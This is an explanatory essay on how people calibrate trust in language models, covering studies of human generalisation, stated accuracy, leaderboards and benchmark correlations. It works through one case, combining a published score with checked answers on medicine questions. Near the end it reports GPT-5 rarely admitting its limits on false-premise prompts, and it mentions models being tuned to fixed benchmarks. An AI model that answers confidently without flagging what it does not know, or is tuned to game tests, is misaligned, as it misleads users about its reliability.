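BERT learned to predict people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simpler method, based only on whether the model's first answer was right, did so 60% of the time. People's generalisations are therefore fairly regular. Wrong answers also seem to affect people more than right ones, since BERT predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. That is reasonable if people initially expect the model to be right, because a mistake then surprises them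 more.

The same habits can mislead people about language models. After seeing a correct answer to a question about Hume's moral philosophy, people became more confident of a correct answer to a question about which of two people had clearly done wrong. One had stuck a knife in someone's heart, and the other had taken away his son's games for skipping school. Meta's Llama-2 70B got the Hume question right and the stabbing question wrong. It also worked out where one football player ended up after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

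Researchers can also infer too much from a model's success on one task. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns those who use language models in place of human participants that a model that can define a metaphor may not recognise one. Models frequently pass one test of a concept but fail another that would be easy for any person who understood it.

### Why a better model can serve people worse

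Suppose a weaker model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, and people can easily tell which ones, so they use it only for those 40. A stronger model answers 80 correctly, including the same 40. But people can't tell which 20 it will get wrong, so they use it for all 100 and get 20 wrong answers.

In this example, the stronger model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the weaker model gives 40 right answers and no wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model is the better choice, with a net benefit of 80 − 20 = 60 against the weaker model's 40. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the stronger model's net benefit is 80 − 9 × 20 = −100, while the weaker model's is still 40.

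Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model can answer everything another can, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some pattern of use under which the weaker one does better. The proof doesn't show that people use models that way, so the researchers also compared eight models: Alpaca 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, StripedHyena Nous 7B, three sizes of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They considered users with different amounts to lose from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does *α* times as much harm as a right one does good, a person should use the model only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). Kalai and colleagues' rule for abstaining uses the same threshold. When *α* is 99, the threshold is 99%.

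The table shows results for three of the eight models. A score closer to 1 means that people's expectations matched the model's answers better. As the threshold rises, the model's mistakes count for more in the score.

| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

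Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models "can do worse on the instances people choose to use them for".

I think the comparison suggests only that GPT-4's greater ability hadn't made its remaining mistakes any easier to foresee. The gap between the best and worst models at the 99% threshold is just 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs in the comparison are BERT's estimates of what people would think. The scoring also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so at this threshold GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer. The score is very nearly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model got wrong. They would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, and about 61% confident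 in Alpaca on those it got wrong.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models, and the result is hard to guess. The best models now get most MMLU questions right, which leaves fewer mistakes to mislead people, but those mistakes could be harder to predict. People's expectations may also have changed. Regular users have seen hundreds of answers, but Vafa and colleagues point out that they measured reactions to only one at a time. They also point out that the function could shift as people learn what models can do.

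### What a stated accuracy does to trust

A published score is most helpful if it leads people to trust an AI system about the right amount. The experiments on this mostly used older, narrower programs that sorted cases into two groups, rather than chatbots.

In the first experiment of *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. They made each prediction, saw a program's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers told some people that the program had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same forty cases and the same program predictions. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four programs with those accuracies that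 made identical predictions on the forty cases.

The stated accuracy significantly affected how often people switched to the program's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, each person saw how many of the first twenty cases she and the program had got right. The program's score was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy had a smaller effect. Offering people ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

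In a second experiment, the stated accuracy continued to matter after people learned that the program had got every case right. When they learned that it had got only 55% right, the stated figure had at most a very small effect. They were sensible to discount it, because a program that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer cases out of 20 right only about once in 17,000 tries. It would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so a person who read "90%" and then saw 80% had no strong reason to discard the original figure.

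A third experiment found that the accuracy people saw in practice affected their trust, whatever figure they had started with. But they read that accuracy off a screen, and someone who knew the right answers had done the marking. The daughter's position is closer to that of the participants in the first half, who had only the stated figure.

People can easily misjudge a program's accuracy when they have to form their own impression of it. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of invented programs that decided whether a sentence was about buying a laptop or a jacket. Three of the programs were right 73% of the time. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood, another on difficult ones, and the third on sentences that could have been about either product. People rated the three differently,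 and a mistake lowered a program's rating less when the sentence was harder for a person to classify. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions may find every question about them hard, and so may not mark a chatbot down much for any of its mistakes on the subject.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with an AI system that assesses photographs of skin for signs of melanoma. In October 2025, 418 adults in the UK learned the system's overall accuracy and then judged fifteen of its predictions. On average, they rated their trust at 70 out of 100 and estimated the accuracy at 72%. Their ratings didn't become better calibrated over the course of the experiment. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers didn't show them the correct diagnoses, and Jones and colleagues had found that an adviser's record made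 a clear difference only when people saw the right answers.

Which fifteen predictions people happened to see mattered more than what they read beforehand. Some participants learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the system's prediction. They rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who had seen no examples, but their answers on a general trust questionnaire did not clearly differ.

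Some programs also display a confidence figure with each prediction. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a program's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than these figures on whether people followed its predictions. If the confidence figures are sound, people would do better to give them more weight, because overall accuracy also covers many cases unlike the one they are judging.

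### When any number will do

Stating a program's accuracy can raise people's trust in it even when the figure doesn't justify that trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, people got 51% right, about the same as guessing, while a program got 87% right. People who saw the program's prediction for each review got 62% right, and those who were also told its accuracy was about 87% got 75% right.

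Lai and Tan then gave other participants false accuracy figures for the same program. As the figure fell from 87% to 70%, 60% and 50%, people followed the program somewhat less. But even at 50%, they followed it more than people who had seen no figure. A program that is right half the time on a choice between two answers is no more accurate than a coin toss, so the figure should have discouraged them. The extra trust helped them only because the program was actually far more accurate than 50%.

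People may have taken the presence of a figure as a sign that someone had tested the program properly. Or any extra detail may make a verdict more convincing, since highlighting random words in the reviews also raised trust.

Adding a short explanation of the percentage removed most of the effect. Some participants read that the program had an accuracy of about 50%, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They followed it about 10% less than people who had seen only the percentage, and not significantly more or less than people who had seen no figure. The "5 out of 10" wording may make it easier to picture the five mistakes.

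Lai and Tan tried this wording only with 50% and 60%, so they couldn't tell whether it helps people understand a figure or just makes any program sound worse. Trying it with the true 87% would have helped separate these explanations, because a wording that improves understanding shouldn't reduce trust that a program deserves. A chatbot publisher could still reasonably add "wrong about one time in four" to a score of 76%, since the phrase is true and easy to follow, but this experiment doesn't show how much it would change what readers do.

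Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, found that people were similarly insensitive to a program's stated accuracy. In two difficult tasks, 175 adults tried to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. They often saw a program's recommendation, and sometimes short videos about the program. One video gave the program's accuracy on that kind of picture, which ranged from 72% to 93%.

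People who watched the accuracy video agreed with the program more, both when it was right and when it made errors that gave no warning. Yet among them, trust did not correlate with the stated accuracy. Some of the extra agreement may have come from differences between people who chose to watch and those who didn't. But when the researchers made everyone watch all the videos, people still agreed with the program 8 percentage points more on the crowd photographs than when they saw only its recommendations. The increase for the animals was smaller and could have been chance.

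Wrong recommendations made people much less accurate. Without advice, people correctly identified 58% of the animals that the program got wrong, but with its advice they correctly identified only about 22%. Knowledge of mathematics and machine learning helped, but even the most knowledgeable group followed wrong recommendations.

The accuracy figures in the videos were true but didn't apply to the questions people were answering. Suresh and colleagues had picked those questions so that half of the program's recommendations were wrong, and the participants had no way of knowing this. A chatbot user is in the same position if her questions are much harder than the ones used to test the chatbot.

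These results conflict with Yin's less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues had over ten times as many participants, tried a wider range of accuracy figures, and repeated the figure beside every prediction, so they could have detected an effect that Suresh and colleagues missed. Lai and Tan also found that trust fell slightly as the figure fell. Together, the experiments suggest that people respond to how high a stated accuracy is, but less than they should.

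It isn't clear how far this applies to chatbots. The programs in these experiments gave a verdict, sometimes with highlighted words or a picture, but couldn't give arguments for it. A chatbot gives reasons for its answer, and a user may have forgotten its published score by the time she reads them. Jones and colleagues did use a language model that gave arguments for its answers, but they varied its past record rather than a published score.

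### People who choose models at work

Two groups of researchers asked people how they use scores when choosing a model. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. The interviewees struggled to connect a leaderboard score with what a model would do for their own project. Even the technical staff weren't familiar with specific benchmarks such as MMLU.

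The same people said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the model at the top. A person who doesn't know what 88% on MMLU means can still see that it is higher than 86%, so the ranking is the only part of the table she can use. She may then pass over a model that would do the job equally well and use less energy, which matters to the city.

Samson and colleagues built an overview that replaces raw quality scores with ratings from 1 to 5. It gives separate ratings for how often a model is right and how well it admits what it doesn't know, because the city's advisers preferred a model that is open about its limits to one that writes fluently but is unreliable. Broad ratings discourage people from reading much into a one-point lead in raw scores, but they can make two nearly equal models look different when their scores fall on either side of a boundary.

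Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers and reported that all of them distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. Seven knew that companies could tune their models to fixed benchmarks. One said that a ranking was like "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess that narrows down which models to try. Distrusting leaderboards and using them is consistent, because a weak clue is still useful when the alternative is to try every model, as long as the final choice rests on better evidence.

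Seven of the eight people relied mainly on recommendations from others, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. A recommendation may be less independent than it seems, because the colleague who makes it may have started from the same leaderboard.

All eight people preferred rankings based on public votes over fixed benchmarks, partly because the questions come from real users. Such votes are weak evidence of accuracy, however. One person didn't understand what a score of 68% or 72% on the MMLU benchmark meant.

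The claim that all eight kept using leaderboards needs qualifying. Only three described using them to narrow down their options, and five had known little or nothing about them before the study. The interviewer showed everyone examples to start the discussion, so some of the distrust may have been a first reaction to something new.

Neither group consists of lay users, and both are small. It seems safe to infer that most lay users would also struggle to interpret a benchmark score, since people with far more technical knowledge do. There is much weaker reason to think they would pick the top model, because the Amsterdam staff were predicting their own behaviour in a job that requires them to compare many models. Most chatbot users don't have to do this, and may use the one that came with their phone or that a friend recommended. Since more than half of a group of computer scientists had barely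 heard of leaderboards, the daughter may be unusual in knowing that her chatbot is in second place.

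## What a record can support

The best argument for using records is that AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a record can be useful even when the new question differs somewhat from the old ones. If the daughter's chatbot scores highly on law, mathematics and programming, those scores are some evidence that it will answer well about medicines, even if no test question mentioned a drug.

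### How scores rise and fall together

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a programming test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test does.

Factor analysis is a method from intelligence testing for finding a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why scores vary together. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three such factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The results differ partly because the researchers chose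 different models and tests, but both studies found far fewer factors than tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one number per model is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

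where *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark climb as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit the known results, which were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, although the researchers had fitted it to the same scores.

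In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results. The median error was 4.6 percentage points.

Most users have seen far fewer scores than that. For 27 models that the researchers treated as new releases, the typical error was 9.2 points when they knew one of the model's scores and 4.8 points when they knew five. Both figures understate the error on the unknown scores, because they count the known scores as perfect predictions.

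### What the common factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that general capability accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much smaller pattern in the remaining variation was only borderline significant, but it mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were better than expected at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench.

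Epoch AI's analysis offers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have a single underlying ability that helps with everything, or they may have many separate abilities that improve together because companies work on all of them at once. The small Claude pattern is weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming.

Whether an AI has one underlying ability or many separate ones matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. If there is one underlying ability, it should also help with a question about a rare blood thinner. If companies have to work on each ability separately, the AI may not do well on that question, because a company has little reason to work on a task that no customer asks about and no test covers.

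A common factor can also come from the choice of models. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when a comparison covers many years, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Someone choosing between this year's models should expect less agreement between tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the common factor often just reflects model size. Size could still help predict how well a model will do on a new task, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two models of similar size.

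### Better doesn't mean usually right

Three models might score 90%, 80% and 70% on an exam, and 45%, 40% and 35% on questions about rare drugs. The models rank in the same order on both tests and the scores are perfectly correlated, but even the best model gets most of the drug questions wrong.

In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's expected score depends on both its capability, *C*, and the difficulty of the questions, *D*. With *α* set to 1, a model whose capability is two units above an exam's difficulty should score 88% on the exam, but only 50% on drug questions whose difficulty equals its capability. Nobody has worked out *D* for questions about the father's drug, so the model's success rate on them can't be predicted from *C* alone. Epoch AI likewise says that an index value means nothing by itself. It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and neither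 number is a percentage.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted percentage scores, but only for benchmarks on which at least eight models already had scores. Those existing scores show how hard the benchmark is. The method can estimate a model's missing score, but it can't provide a success rate for a kind of question on which nobody has marked any answers.

Researchers who study other kinds of AI have reached similar conclusions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that scores on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture, are a poor guide to error rates on other pictures. But it also concludes that models which do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other picture tests. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of test data generally affected models' scores more than their ranking.

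### Three uses for a score

A score is most useful for ruling out a clearly worse model. If one chatbot scores far below the others on many different tests, it will probably do worse on questions about medicines too. The daughter can avoid it without knowing how often any of them is right.

She can also use scores to choose between two models whose scores are far apart. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one score hidden, their predictions ranked the models correctly 83.8% of the time. This rose to 92.1% when the true scores were at least five points apart. But even a wide lead can mislead her if one of the models is specialised. A large lead in programming, for example, might come from a company's work on programming and not carry over to medicine.

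Scores are weakest as an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. To estimate that chance, a user needs a success rate for questions like hers on a system like the one she uses. A published score may be all she has, but she can improve on it by having some of the chatbot's answers checked.

### Combining a score with checked answers

Suppose she finds a published score of 90% on questions about medicines. She also picks twelve of her chatbot's answers about medicines at random and asks a pharmacist to check them, and three are wrong. She now has two estimates of the chatbot's accuracy, 90% from the published score and 75% from her sample.

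A standard way to combine the published score with her own results is to treat the score as a small number of answers she has already marked. If she counts it as ten answers, nine of them are right. Nine of the twelve she marked herself were also right, so the total is 18 out of 22, or about 82%.

The weight of ten is a judgement about how relevant the published score is to her questions. It implies that the chatbot's success rate on them would typically differ from 90% by about nine points. The table shows the results for larger and smaller expected differences.

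| Weight given to the published 90% | Typical difference she expects | Right answers out of total | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Score ignored | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| 4 | 13 points | 12.6 of 16 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 points | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| 50 | 4 points | 54 of 62 | 87% |
| 100 | 3 points | 99 of 112 | 88% |

A test's weight shouldn't automatically match its number of questions. Having thousands of questions makes the score precise for those questions, but she mainly doubts whether it applies to her own. A different mix of questions alone could lower a score from 90% to 75%. She should give the test less weight if it is old, was run through the API, or covers mostly common drugs.

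She also shouldn't add another ten answers for every good score she finds, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A high mark in law and another in mathematics are partly the same evidence.

The published score could still be right despite the three mistakes in her sample. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, about one in nine samples of twelve would contain at least three mistakes. The combined estimate is also uncertain. If a weight of ten is reasonable, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 64% and 95%.

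### How sure she needs to be

Whether 82% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a recipe, it probably is. But if acting on a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, she should act only if she is more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure. At 82%, a hundred such decisions would bring 82 units of benefit and 18 × 20 = 360 units of harm. Acting at 82% makes sense only if a wrong answer does less than about four and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

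Few records can justify 95% confidence. If all twelve of her checked answers had been right, the estimate would have been 21 out of 22, or just over 95%. After three mistakes, she would need another 63 right answers in a row to reach 95%. Some published scores are high enough. Gemini, for example, scored 97.6% on patients' questions about cancer drugs, but it would fall below 95% if it did three points worse on her questions.

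The threshold depends on the answer as well as the subject. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that her father should avoid the painkiller, he has a sore knee until Monday. If it wrongly tells her that he can take it, he could have a serious bleed. The same 82% can be reason enough to follow the first answer but not the second.

### Figures that would tell users more

Publishing results by subject would be an improvement. Epoch AI already has separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These can show that a model is stronger in mathematics than its general index suggests, but they compare models and don't measure how often one is right. The percentage of correct answers in each subject would be more useful to the daughter, as long as each subject has enough questions. At 90% accuracy, 100 questions give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

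A longer test isn't always better. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied tests of AI agents, which use software and other tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a test ranks models. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.1. They projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. That would help someone who wants a good all-round model, but the daughter needs a test with many questions on one narrow subject.

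Testers could also use the chat interface and report the date of the test. Wang and colleagues did both when they compared chatbots with their APIs, and they have released their software so that others can monitor chatbots in the same way. They sent no more than 150 questions every three hours, and cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. At that pace, putting the full set to one chatbot five times would take about four months. It would be easier for testers to state how they accessed the model whenever they publish a score, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

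Hardy and colleagues' results are another reason to test the finished product, since the software around an agent can change which model looks best. The benchmarks ranked complete systems very reliably (0.94 to 0.99) but ranked the models inside them much less reliably (0.15 to 0.84).

Publishers could also show how often a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis and OpenAI already do this for some tests, and the results can change which model looks better. The city of Amsterdam's overview goes further by giving models a separate rating for admitting limits. For this rating, Samson and colleagues had various language models generate prompts in Dutch, then checked and corrected them by hand. The final 530 prompts include questions with false premises and questions that lack necessary information. GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy among the models they tested, but it acknowledged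 its limits on only 14% of these prompts, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o.

In the overview, GPT-5 therefore gets 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 1 out of 5 for honesty. The accuracy rating alone doesn't show whether the model will say when it doesn't know. The honesty result may not apply to everyday use, however, because the researchers kept GPT-5's reasoning to a minimum. They recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist and suggest testing the models on the actual task before choosing one.

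A figure with all these improvements might read: "Free plan, chat interface, September 2026. Of 400 patients' questions about medicines, the chatbot answered 320 correctly and 28 wrongly, and declined to answer 52." The daughter could work out that about 8% of the answers it gave were wrong, and she could reasonably give this figure far more weight than ten answers. She would then put the chance that an answer is right at close to 92%, which is still too low to act on if a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good.
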